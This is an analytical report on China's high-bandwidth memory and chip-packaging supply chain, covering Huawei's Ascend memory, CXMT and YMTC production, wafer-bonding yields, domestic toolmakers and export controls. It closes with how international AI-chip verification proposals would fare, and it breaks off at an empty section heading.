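By late 2026 there was no public evidence that Fujian Jinhua, XMC or YMTC was selling HBM. According to Tom's Hardware, Fujian Jinhua makes custom DDR4 on a 25-nanometre process, at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and sends about 90% of it to Huawei. The site calls Fujian Jinhua's HBM unproven.

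SwaySure, a DRAM company in Shenzhen that Huawei reportedly backs, is further behind. It started in 2022 with state investment and is still building its first line, which will use a 28-nanometre process. Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis doubts that such a line could make HBM. The same doubt applies to Fujian Jinhua, whose process is only slightly finer.

Since early 2024, XMC has been building an HBM line to process 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm any production. If the dies were the size of SK hynix's HBM3 dies, 3,000 wafers would be enough for about 225,000 eight-die stacks a month before losses, or 56,000 at CXMT's reported yield of 25%. XMC is mainly a foundry for microcontrollers and NOR flash, which stores device software. It doesn't sell DRAM, so it would probably have to stack another company's dies. In June 2026 YMTC's parent agreed to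 sell its 39% stake in XMC to a state-backed Wuhan investor, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026).

YMTC was also working towards HBM. Reuters reported in September 2025 that it was developing through-silicon vias (TSVs) for stacking DRAM and might use part of its third Wuhan factory for DRAM (relayed in TrendForce, *China's NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV*, 2025). A year later, YMTC was running about 5,000 wafers a month of memory for phones as a test and did not plan to mass-produce that design. It had set aside about half of the third factory's output for DRAM, but that production depends on a newer design passing its qualification tests.

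### HiBL, HiZQ and the Ascend roadmap

Huawei executive Eric Xu announced the two memories in September 2025. He said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) that Huawei would package each with the same Ascend 950 processor die to make two different chips. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, a cheaper and slower memory, and is meant for recommendation systems and for "prefill", the stage in which a language model reads the user's prompt. The Ascend 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0 and is meant for training and for "decode", in which the model writes its answer one token at a time and needs far more memory bandwidth than in prefill.

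Xu planned the Ascend 960 for late 2027, with twice the 950's computing power, memory capacity and bandwidth. Huawei later split the 960 into two versions as well and moved the faster version up to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). The table shows each chip's memory. The 960 figures are from unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026).

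| Chip | Launch | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, as planned | First quarter of 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR on the Atlas 350 card | March 2026 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027, planned | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027, planned | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |

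The Ascend 970 is due in late 2028 with 14.4 terabytes per second, 1.5 times the 960DT's bandwidth.

Huawei launched the Atlas 350, the first card with the 950PR, on 20 March 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) gives its memory capacity as 112 GB and its bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes per second, both exactly seven-eighths of the planned figures. This suggests that the memory has eight equal parts, each supplying 16 GB and 200 gigabytes per second, and that the card uses seven of them. The card's peak speed in the 4-bit FP4 format is 1.56 petaflops, about a fifth below the planned 2 petaflops. Huawei may be selling packages with some faulty parts switched off, as it probably did with the cores of the 910B, or it may be keeping the full version for another product.

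### What the figures imply about the memory

HiBL 1.0 seems too slow to be HBM, though Huawei calls it a type of HBM. Eight of the older HBM2E stacks used in the 910C hold 128 GB, the same as HiBL, and provide twice the bandwidth. If HiBL used eight stacks with the usual 1,024-bit interface, each pin would carry only 1.6 gigabits per second, which is slower than the original HBM2 standard.

Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, and may come from CXMT. It cites a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies for HBM. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X runs at 10.7 gigabits per second per pin, so 1.6 terabytes per second would take about 1,200 data lines, compared with 8,192 for eight HBM stacks. At the 50 wires per millimetre of an ordinary substrate layer, those lines would take up 24 mm of width in one layer or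 12 mm in two. The 950PR could therefore do without an interposer for its memory, although its two processor dies may still need one to connect to each other.

The 950DT's memory looks much more like standard HBM. Epoch AI describes a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version, 4 terabytes per second. This suggests that both have the same number of stacks, and the two-to-three ratio of their capacities fits stacks of 8 and 12 dies. The next table divides the memory of the 144 GB version and the 960DT among different numbers of stacks, assuming a 1,024-bit interface, and compares the results with Nvidia's B300, which has eight stacks of HBM3E.

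| Chip | Stacks | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Data rate per pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 4 | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 6 | 24 GB | 0.67 TB/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| Ascend 960DT | 8 | 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |
| Ascend 960DT | 12 | 24 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |

Epoch AI counts four HBM sites on the 950DT. The 950DT's memory would then match four of the B300's stacks exactly, with 24-gigabit dies. CXMT's HBM3 uses 16-gigabit dies, so it would need 18 layers to reach 36 GB per stack, more than the HBM3 standard allows. CXMT's HBM3E might fit, but if it performs like SK hynix's HBM3, as one of Reuters' sources said, four stacks would supply about 3.3 terabytes per second instead of 4. A six-stack layout would suit CXMT's HBM3 much better, but it contradicts Epoch AI's count.

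The 960DT is more demanding. If it used eight stacks, each would have to run at nearly full HBM3E speed, well beyond what CXMT has reportedly reached. Twelve stacks of ordinary HBM3 would be enough, but they would need a much larger package.

The 960's size is a problem even with eight memory stacks. Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, and expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process. If Huawei doubles the computing power by doubling the silicon, the processor dies will cover about 1,600 mm² and the eight stacks another 850 mm². The total of 2,450 mm² is 95% of SJ Semiconductor's 3-reticle limit for silicon interposers, before allowing for gaps between dies or separate input/output dies. Huawei would probably have to split the chip across two interposers, as it seems to have done with the 910C, or use silicon bridges, which SJ Semiconductor was still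 developing in mid-2026.

### Who makes HiZQ

Huawei has not explained where or how either memory is made, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The company has no memory factory of its own, so "proprietary" can refer only to the design or the brand.

Epoch AI's model for 2026 includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC, and another 80,000 with smuggled stacks. The 240,000 figure looks too high. At four stacks each and Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield, those chips would need 1.2 million working stacks. But CXMT expected to begin limited HBM3E production only around the end of the year, and nobody has confirmed any production at XMC.

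The launch schedule also suggests that the 950DT uses foreign memory. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), Huawei planned to offer the chip through its cloud service in August. That was more than two months before Reuters reported that CXMT was sending HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers. Huawei may have received early stacks from CXMT's first small run, but probably not enough for a product. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would take at least 640,000 stacks.

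*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a November report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The smuggling method resembles one that SemiAnalysis described in 2025 and thought had stopped, in which HBM enters China attached to a weak processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, and many of the stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The report relies on unnamed dealers and gives no volumes.

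If the report is right, the 960DT must accept stacks with the standard JEDEC interface, because that is what the Korean companies sell. Huawei's own HBM for this chip would then have to follow the standard closely enough to be interchangeable with the Korean stacks.

A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four would cost $16,000, or about 108,000 yuan, more than 40% of the 950DT's price. The 950PR probably contains no HBM, but its price rose by about a third in 2026 as well, from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan. Ordinary DRAM was also scarce and expensive that year.

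### The design listed for ISSCC

The draft programme for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), published on 23 November 2026, lists a Huawei paper scheduled for 16 February 2027. IT之家's *华为将在 ISSCC 2027 展示五层混合键合 HBM、逻辑芯片 3D 堆叠等先进技术* (2026) reports that a Huawei team in Shenzhen wrote it. The paper's title describes a custom HBM that includes memory controllers and joins five layers by hybrid bonding of whole wafers. Its interface has 64 channels and 4,096 data lines, twice as many lines as HBM4.

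A wide interface can make up for slow memory, which suits a company that has to rely on DRAM makers a few generations behind SK hynix. An interface with 4,096 lines carries about 1 terabyte per second at 2 gigabits per second per pin, the speed of the original HBM2. That matches one of the B300's HBM3E stacks. At HBM4's 8 gigabits, it would carry 4.1 terabytes per second.

The comparison with HBM4 may be misleading, however. In standard HBM, the memory controllers are on the processor, so the data lines have to cross the interposer. The title of Huawei's paper places the controllers in the memory. It doesn't specify where the 4,096 lines run, but they could run only between the controllers and the DRAM inside the stack, with a different link to the processor.

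It also doesn't specify what the five layers are. The most likely arrangement is four DRAM wafers and one logic wafer for the controllers. With dies as large and dense as those in SK hynix's HBM3, four DRAM layers would hold only about 8 GB. To reach the 36 GB of an HBM3E stack, each die would need to be about 450 mm², more than four times as large.

Intel, the Japanese company SAIMEMORY and the Taiwanese foundry PSMC have developed a comparable DRAM, with eight layers bonded as whole wafers, that also trades capacity for bandwidth. TrendForce cites an estimate of about 5.3 terabytes per second for a 171 mm² module, which holds only 10 GB. Huawei's design may likewise be better suited to serving as a small, fast memory close to the processor than to replacing HBM3E.

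Barrientos notes in *Huawei Says It Can Beat Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron* that the programme omits the speed per pin, total bandwidth, capacity, power consumption and yield. It also gives no manufacturer or production date, and nothing links the design to the 960DT. ISSCC papers usually report measurements from working chips, so Huawei has probably had test stacks made, but that is little evidence that anyone can produce them in volume.

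### Bonding whole wafers

To build such a stack, the factory bonds two finished wafers face to face. It then thins the back of the upper wafer by grinding, adds copper pads there, and bonds on the next wafer. A five-layer stack takes four bonds. The factory saws the stacks apart only at the end.

Bumpless wafer-to-wafer bonding leaves no gaps to fill with film or molding compound. The thinned silicon always stays attached to a thick wafer, so no one has to pick up and accurately place a loose die 30 µm thick, a step that has reportedly caused trouble for CXMT. Wafer-to-wafer bonding is also faster than stacking die by die, which takes 2,400 placements to add four layers to a wafer with 600 dies, or more than an hour on a bonder that places 2,000 an hour.

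The process probably replaces the microbumps of ordinary HBM but not its through-silicon vias (TSVs), although unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) reports that it replaces both. Two wafers bonded face to face can exchange signals directly, but a third can reach the first only through the wafer between them. The eight-layer DRAM from SAIMEMORY and its partners contains TSVs, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). A Chinese factory making Huawei's design would therefore probably still need etchers for deep holes, though the vias can be much shorter if the wafers are very thin.

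The main disadvantage of wafer-to-wafer bonding is yield. The dies are still part of the wafer when they are bonded, so the factory can't remove bad ones, and each bad die spoils its whole stack. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that defects fall at random, that each wafer has the same share of good dies, and that bonding itself causes no losses.

| Good dies on each wafer | Good five-layer stacks | Good dies wasted in bad stacks |
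|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 90% | 59% | 34% |
| 80% | 33% | 59% |
| 70% | 17% | 76% |

The last row is close to the yield ZDNet Korea reported for CXMT's ordinary DRAM. With twelve layers instead of five, even if 90% of dies were good, only 28% of stacks would be, which may be why Huawei stopped at five. Larger dies would make the losses worse, since each is more likely to contain a defect. The factory can recover some of these losses by adding spare circuits, pairing wafers whose defects fall in the same places, or switching off faulty channels.

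At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK hynix packaging executive Jaesik Lee ruled out hybrid bonding for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Lee was describing stacks of 16 and 20 layers, and SK hynix has less reason to hurry than Huawei. Huawei's five-layer design is much easier to bond, so success with it would not show that Huawei had overtaken SK hynix in bonding.

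### YMTC's experience and the missing manufacturer

YMTC has been bonding wafers longer than any other Chinese memory maker. In its Xtacking method, it builds the flash memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two by hybrid bonding. Samsung licensed the patents in February 2025, which is good evidence that the method works in volume. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* lists wafer bonding among the strongest areas for China's equipment makers.

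Flash is easier to bond, though. The hundreds of layers in a modern flash chip are films deposited on one wafer, so Xtacking normally takes one bond, while Huawei's design takes four. If each bond succeeded for 95% of the dies, one bond would leave 95% of them working and four would leave 81%. Flash also tolerates defects because the controller can skip bad blocks and correct errors. DRAM has spare rows and columns but tolerates fewer defects, and it loses its data faster when hot, which matters if the memory controllers are in the same stack.

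YMTC would also need suitable DRAM wafers, and its own DRAM is still at the testing stage. CXMT makes plenty of DRAM but has no bonded product on the market. It is catching up on bonding and will present a hybrid-bonded 32-gigabit DDR5 chip at the same conference. XMC offers 3D integration as a foundry service, and SJ Semiconductor is developing wafer-to-wafer bonding too. Any of these companies, or two working together, could have made Huawei's test stacks.

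Huawei has some experience with the technique. According to Epoch AI, its 2026 flagship phone processor divides part of its logic between two bonded layers. Huawei will also present a hybrid-bonded phone processor at ISSCC. Phones sell in the tens of millions, so making their processors provides far more bonding practice than making accelerators could. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to stack logic in an Ascend chip until 2030, because larger dies have lower yields and run hotter.

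## Where the tools came from

CXMT, SJ Semiconductor and whoever bonded Huawei's test stacks needed many of the same machines. In 2026 Chinese companies still bought many of them abroad, often legally. Chinese toolmakers had established products for polishing and copper plating, and SJ Semiconductor was running Chinese grinding and dicing machines in trial production. There was little evidence that Chinese machines were being used in volume to stack HBM, or for much of the inspection and testing.

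### Purchases from abroad

In 2024 CXMT ordered HBM equipment from American and Japanese suppliers, and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research received export licences to supply it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. The article did not list the machines, but between them the two companies make tools for every main step in making a through-silicon via (TSV): etchers, deposition tools, copper platers and polishers. CXMT may therefore have equipped its first HBM line with American via tools before BIS restricted TSV etchers by type that December. It can keep using any such machines, but a factory that makes advanced DRAM would normally need a licence for American spare parts.

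Some other buyers had a few weeks' notice. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended its rules on foreign-made tools to 16 listed companies, it gave suppliers until 31 December to comply.

Japanese and Dutch companies could keep selling most packaging tools after that because BIS exempts them. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called the exemptions for allies one of the most significant gaps in the controls and proposed suspending them until allied governments adopt matching restrictions. Suspending the exemptions would affect packaging less than it seems, because BIS restricts grinders and bonders only for certain buyers. An unlisted company such as JCET could still import these tools.

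SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since 2020 but still seems to receive American goods. It warns investors that its supplies would suffer if its suppliers could no longer get American licences and Chinese replacements came too slowly. It does business in yuan, dollars, yen and euros. The yen and euros are consistent with purchases of Japanese and European machines or materials, though some could come from sales. The amount it owed suppliers rose by 741 million yuan in the first half of 2026, mainly because it bought more production equipment. It did not say how much of the equipment was Chinese.

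### Etching the vias

Lam Research and Applied Materials are the main American suppliers of deep silicon etchers. Their largest Chinese competitors are Naura, in Beijing, and AMEC, in Shanghai.

Naura has about 30% of China's market for etchers. It has adapted its etching, deposition and cleaning machines for HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production by the end*, which relays reporting by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz. These machines could cut the vias, line them and prepare wafers for bonding. Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready they were for mass production, and it was unclear whether CXMT had qualified any of them.

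Naura's own supply chain is also under pressure. Rhodium Group reports that the US added Naura to the Entity List on 2 December 2024, so its suppliers need licences to sell it American parts.

A Chinese etcher could be useful even if it were slow. HBM dies end up 30 to 50 µm thick, so their vias need to be about 50 µm deep. At 7 µm per minute, the speed above which BIS restricts an etcher, etching them takes about seven minutes per wafer. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to process about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 1,000 a day. That would take about 119 hours of machine time a day, or five etching chambers running around the clock. At half the speed, CXMT would need ten. Real lines would need more, because narrow vias etch slowly and machines stop for loading and cleaning, but the number would still be manageable.

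Uniformity is harder to improve by adding machines. If via depth varies by 2%, the BIS limit, a 50 µm via is off by up to 1 µm. At 5%, the error is up to 2.5 µm, and the thinning step has to compensate for the difference. CXMT's trouble with TSVs could equally come from its etchers, filling, thinning or inexperience.

### Lining and plating

Piotech, in Shenyang, makes tools that deposit thin films, and it has expanded into equipment for 3D integration, the stacking and joining of wafers and dies. Its auditor, Pan-China (2025), explained the company's development stages to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. In the alpha stage, Piotech builds a prototype and tests it in-house. In the beta stage, a customer tries the machine on a production line. Volume production, the gamma stage, starts only after the customer is satisfied.

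These stages help in reading the accounts because once a project is far enough along, a company can capitalise its development spending, recording it as an asset instead of an expense. Pan-China compared how Chinese toolmakers do this. The table shows the projects closest to packaging.

| Company | Project | Capitalised spending (million yuan) | When capitalising starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piotech | Tools for 3D integration | 9.6 in January–September 2025 | After the prototype passes in-house tests |
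| ACM Shanghai | Wet-processing tools for advanced packaging | 2.9 in 2022, 8.6 in 2024, 10.6 in the first half of 2025 | After the design passes a feasibility review |
| Hwatsing | Precision grinder for thinning 300 mm wafers | 7.8 in 2024, 0.4 in the first half of 2025 | Not disclosed |

Piotech's figure means at least one of its 3D-integration tools had reached customer trials by September 2025. It covers only part of the effort, because Piotech capitalised nothing before 2025 and still expensed most of its research spending. ACM Shanghai's figures are larger but are weaker evidence of readiness, because the company starts capitalising when a machine exists only as drawings.

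Piotech is preparing for much higher sales. It planned a 1.77 billion yuan factory in Shenyang to make up to 600 machines a year, three times the capacity of its recent project in Shanghai. It also planned a 2.09 billion yuan research centre for deposition tools, including some for 3D integration, with a 261 million yuan test line for running short sequences of steps. Most of the machines would probably go to chip fabs.

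Copper plating is a safer area for Chinese buyers. ACM Shanghai, the main subsidiary of the American-listed company ACM Research, sells platers and cleaning machines to both fabs and packaging companies. Liao lists ACM Shanghai's products for vias and other packaging steps. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Ebara of Japan sell foreign alternatives. BIS has no tool entry for copper platers, so a Japanese one is also easy to import.

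### Polishing, thinning and dicing

Hwatsing, in Tianjin, became known for chemical-mechanical polishing, where its main foreign competitors are Applied Materials and Ebara. It now also sells wafer thinning, dicing and edge-trimming machines. Two Japanese companies, Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, have long dominated grinding and dicing, and packaging lines worldwide depend on them.

Hwatsing's established business is polishing, and thinning is newer. In June 2026 Hwatsing was trying to raise up to 4 billion yuan for a Shanghai equipment base, more wafer-reclaiming capacity and research. According to BDO China (2026), Hwatsing's auditor, the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked how far development of its thinning machines had progressed, how much revenue they had produced, and whether the plan served Hwatsing's main business. The exchange would have had little reason to ask this about an established product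 line. But Hwatsing's capitalised spending on its 300 mm grinder almost stopped in 2025. The project was meant to finalise the design, so the most likely reason is that Hwatsing had nearly finished it.

SJ Semiconductor's research list gives the customer's side. One project tests Chinese equipment and materials, with a budget of 80.3 million yuan. The company had spent 54.5 million of that by the end of June 2026, including 15.8 million in the previous six months. The project has five parts:

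| What SJ Semiconductor is testing | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese grinding and dicing machines for multi-chip packages, second phase | Trial production |
| Chinese grinding and dicing materials for multi-chip packages, first phase | Testing and adjustment |
| Chinese grinding and dicing materials for wafer-level packages, second phase | Trial production |
| Chinese materials for silicon-interposer packages | Trial production |
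| Other Chinese materials and equipment for advanced packaging, second phase | Testing and adjustment |

The machines are further along than the matching materials for multi-chip packages. Trial production corresponds roughly to the end of Piotech's beta stage, when a machine is processing a customer's wafers but has not yet been approved for volume production. SJ Semiconductor does not disclose the machines' makers, thickness control, speed or breakage rate, or how many of its existing grinders are Chinese.

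The budget is only 3.5% of the total for the company's current research projects. Testing a machine costs much less than developing a process, so the small share is weak evidence of the company's priorities. SJ Semiconductor says it is diversifying its suppliers and using more local ones to secure supplies, cut costs, shorten delivery times and gain bargaining power. These reasons would apply even without export controls.

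The last and broadest part of the project aims to identify key technologies that China does not control, assess possible replacements, set up a warning system for supply risks and speed up local production of core components. So more than five years after its listing, the company was still identifying some of its dependencies.

### Temporary bonding and lithography for wiring

EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec of Germany are the best-known makers of temporary bonders. Kingsemi, a Shenyang company that makes machines for coating and developing photoresist, offers a Chinese alternative.

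The adhesive matters as much as the bonder. It has to survive the heat of later steps and then come off cleanly without cracking the wafer. Liao names Dinglong and PhiChem as Chinese suppliers working on it. Packaging materials take a long time to qualify because customers test them against heat, humidity, sudden temperature changes and long operation. A packaging company can therefore own a Chinese bonder and still depend on foreign adhesive.

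Redistribution layers need lithography tools that print lines about 2 µm wide, hundreds of times coarser than the finest features on a leading chip. Canon of Japan and Veeco of the United States make such tools. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, has sold packaging versions for years, though its machines for chip fabs are far behind those of ASML, the Dutch market leader.

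Used machines are another source. In 2024 the chemicals company Dalian Bio-Chem planned to invest in Xinhuilian, which buys, reworks and resells lithography and related tools. These tools brought in more than 60% of Xinhuilian's revenue in the first half of that year, at a gross margin of 89%, according to Dalian Bio-Chem's reply to the Shanghai exchange. The margin could mean that buyers paid high prices for scarce machines, or that Xinhuilian recorded only its fee as revenue on some sales.

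中国证券报 (2024), a Chinese securities newspaper, published the company's inventory as of the end of June. It included two lithography machines worth 129 million yuan in total, eight coater-developers worth 97 million in total, an inspection tool and an electron microscope. By the end of August, customers had ordered most of this equipment. At about 64.5 million yuan ($9 million) each, the lithography machines seem expensive for packaging work and may have been meant for chip fabs. The inventory does not identify their makers, but it shows that a Chinese factory can add lithography equipment without ordering from the original manufacturer.

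### Bonders

Foreign makers of the bonders that place dies in 2.5D packages and HBM stacks include ASMPT of Singapore, Besi of the Netherlands and Hanmi of South Korea, which supplies SK hynix. Under the American rules, Besi can ship a bonder from the Netherlands to a specially marked company on the Entity List without a licence, but ASMPT would need one to ship from Singapore. All three can usually sell to other Chinese packaging companies without a licence.

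The Chinese bonder most often reported in connection with HBM comes from Maxwell, which is better known for machines that make solar cells. Tom's Hardware reports that Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder for stacking DRAM dies, but gives no accuracy, speed or customer for it. U-Precision, a Beijing company, also offers equipment for HBM packaging, but exactly what it sells is unclear.

Maxwell's machine is a closer match for SJ Semiconductor's die-to-wafer work than for CXMT's or Huawei's designs. It would not solve CXMT's immediate problem, because CXMT has reportedly chosen MR-MUF, and it may not suit Huawei's five-layer design, which joins whole wafers. SJ Semiconductor's copper pads are 10 µm apart or less. If each pad is 5 µm wide, a placement error of 1 µm in one direction leaves 80% of the pad touching its partner, while an error of 0.2 µm leaves 96%. A bonder for this die-to-wafer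 work therefore needs much finer accuracy than one that places dies on 40 µm microbumps.

Wafer-to-wafer bonding is in a better position because YMTC has used it to make flash memory in large volumes and Piotech sells bonders for it. EV Group is the leading foreign supplier. XMC had bought equipment for its HBM line, including bonders, and planned to use YMTC's hybrid bonding technology, but in early 2026 the line was still incomplete and XMC was still developing its TSV process.

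### Molding, inspection and test

Towa of Japan is the leading supplier of the molding presses that MR-MUF needs. American tool controls do not cover these presses, so Chinese companies have had less reason to replace them quickly.

Liao names several Chinese suppliers of the compound and underfill, including Darbond, PhiChem, Novoray and Hysol Huawei Electronics, which has no connection with Huawei. CXMT was ordering only sample quantities of HBM materials in April 2026, so its suppliers had little chance to prove their materials in its stacks.

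Packaging companies mostly buy inspection machines from KLA and Onto Innovation of the United States and Camtek of Israel. Good inspection matters more when other machines are new, because a factory that changes its etcher, grinder and bonder at once needs to know which one is causing the defects. Tom's Hardware argues that Chinese memory makers would improve their yields more slowly if they switched to new domestic equipment, particularly without proper inspection and test tools.

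Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States supply most of the world's testers for advanced chips. China's Huafeng mainly makes testers for analogue and power chips, which are simpler to test than an AI processor with HBM. The United States added Huafeng's Hong Kong company, AccoTest, to the Entity List on the same day as Naura.

SJ Semiconductor has responded partly by modifying equipment it already owns. It reports that it has upgraded several of its core testers and fixtures and developed its own software to automate them. For 2.5D packages, it is also developing fine probe cards, which carry the needles that touch each die. The test project, which includes its platforms for 500-watt and 1,200-watt packages, has a budget of 35 million yuan. That would pay for adapting equipment but not for designing a high-end tester from scratch.

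### What still depended on imports

The table shows estimates of how much each step depended on foreign machines in late 2026. The ratings are judgements, because no Chinese packaging company has published a full list of its tools.

| Step | Chinese alternative | Dependence on imports |
|---|---|---|
| Via etching | On sale, but use in volume HBM production unconfirmed | Medium |
| Copper plating | Established | Low |
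| Polishing | Established | Low |
| Thinning and dicing | In trial production at SJ Semiconductor | High, probably falling |
| Temporary bonding | Machines on sale, materials still going through qualification | Medium to high |
| Lithography for wiring | Established for packaging, plus used machines | Low to medium |
| Stacking HBM dies | Maxwell and U-Precision, no confirmed volume use | High |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | In use for flash memory | Medium |
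| Molding | Chinese materials further along than machines | High |
| Inspection and test | Mostly for less demanding work | High |

The packaging steps that depend most on foreign tools are mostly ones where suppliers could still sell to many Chinese buyers. Japanese grinders and presses, for example, remained available, so Chinese factories had time to test replacements without stopping production. A sudden Japanese cut-off would hurt more than the American controls on TSV etchers have so far.

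Chinese machines also contain imported parts. A Chinese grinder may need foreign spindles, sensors or motion controls, and Naura's suppliers now need licences to sell it American components. A factory that buys only Chinese machines could therefore still depend on foreign companies for repairs.

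## What watching equipment would and would not have shown

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI development. These plans depend on knowing who makes AI chips and where the chips end up. Some are based on the idea that so few companies can make HBM or do advanced packaging that inspectors could watch them all. China's record since 2020 partly tests that idea, because Chinese companies built up their capacity for both while the United States was trying to limit it.

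### What inspectors would monitor

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher and colleagues, would have an international body monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, then testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each new AI chip until it reached a declared data centre. Factories that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

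The draft also covers machines, and counts packaging tools as AI chip manufacturing equipment. Selling such equipment, even between two member countries, would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines than about chips because a factory could keep making chips for years after its country left the agreement. They consider production feasible to monitor, though they mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat.

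The draft lets members sell each other equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips, but the same packaging tool, such as a grinder or flip-chip bonder, can work on a phone processor or an AI accelerator. Inspectors would have to know what the buyer did with the machine.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue most directly from the concentration of production in a few companies. They note that no company matches TSMC's packaging in scale or yield, and only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. They conclude that tracking new chips, and halting any factory that inspectors can't track, would be enough today. They would also track chipmaking equipment later, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Earlier proposals have paid little attention to equipment. Of the eight they compare, six would track chip production, but only three would inspect chip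 factories and two would restrict equipment exports.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes tracking chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample from manufacture to destruction, helped by cameras and hard-to-forge identifiers. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies would provide separate evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to watching equipment. It proposes a register of critical tools and components, which regulators would trace through the supply chain.

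All of these plans are easier to carry out with few suppliers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that if production spread, new chips would become much harder to track and governments would find the change difficult to reverse.

### When outsiders learned of each route

The table compares the five technical routes that Chinese companies have taken. "Outsiders" means the public, since intelligence agencies may have known more.

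| Route | Status of the key tools | Where the tools came from | When outsiders learned | From what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer (SJ Semiconductor) | Via etchers restricted by type since December 2024 | Not disclosed, partly foreign | Brand in 2019, scale of output in 2025 | Company announcement, then listing prospectus |
| Organic interposer (JCET) | Lithography and plating tools open to unlisted buyers | Not disclosed, foreign and Chinese tools both on sale | July 2021, before volume production | Company announcement |
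| Silicon bridge (SJ Semiconductor) | Via etchers, as for the silicon interposer | Not disclosed | Stage of development in 2026, before any named product | Half-year report |
| Solder-bonded HBM (CXMT) | Via etchers restricted by type, bonders only for some buyers | American and Japanese orders in 2024 | HBM2 in 2024, HBM3E production in 2026 | Unnamed sources and analysts |
| Wafer-to-wafer memory (Huawei) | Bonders restricted only for some buyers | Unknown, foreign and Chinese bonders both on sale | November 2026 | Conference programme |

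The public often learned of these developments late. SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue grew almost ninefold in 2023, but investors saw the figures only when it prepared to list in 2025. CXMT started work on HBM3E as early as 2024, but news of small-scale production came in 2026. Even then, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited anonymous sources because the plans were not public.

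Equipment records did provide an early sign in one case. Applied Materials and Lam Research reportedly needed and received licences for the HBM tools that CXMT ordered in 2024. If so, American officials knew about the HBM line well before CXMT had HBM3 samples. They could learn the buyer and the machine from a licence application, but not how well the finished line would work.

Teardowns gave firmer evidence but came later. The Ascend 910B appeared in technical documents in October 2022, but TechInsights' discovery of a TSMC-made die in one became public only in October 2024. Cutting open a chip can identify who made the silicon, but TechInsights' published findings did not identify who assembled the packages or on which machines. Evidence of bonding was also delayed. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the reviewers Geekerwan found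 stacked logic inside a Huawei phone processor, when Huawei could already make it.

A conference programme can reveal work before a product exists, but it gives little detail. The Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) takes the title of Huawei's memory paper to mean a control chip joined to a stack of five wafers, though the title could equally mean five layers in total.

Tom's Hardware notes a similar split in the sources for its survey of China's memory industry. Factory counts, products and financial results come from filings and company statements, while most information on capacity and HBM progress comes from anonymous reporting. Investors could therefore see CXMT's earnings but not whether its HBM worked.

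### Four ways past the controls

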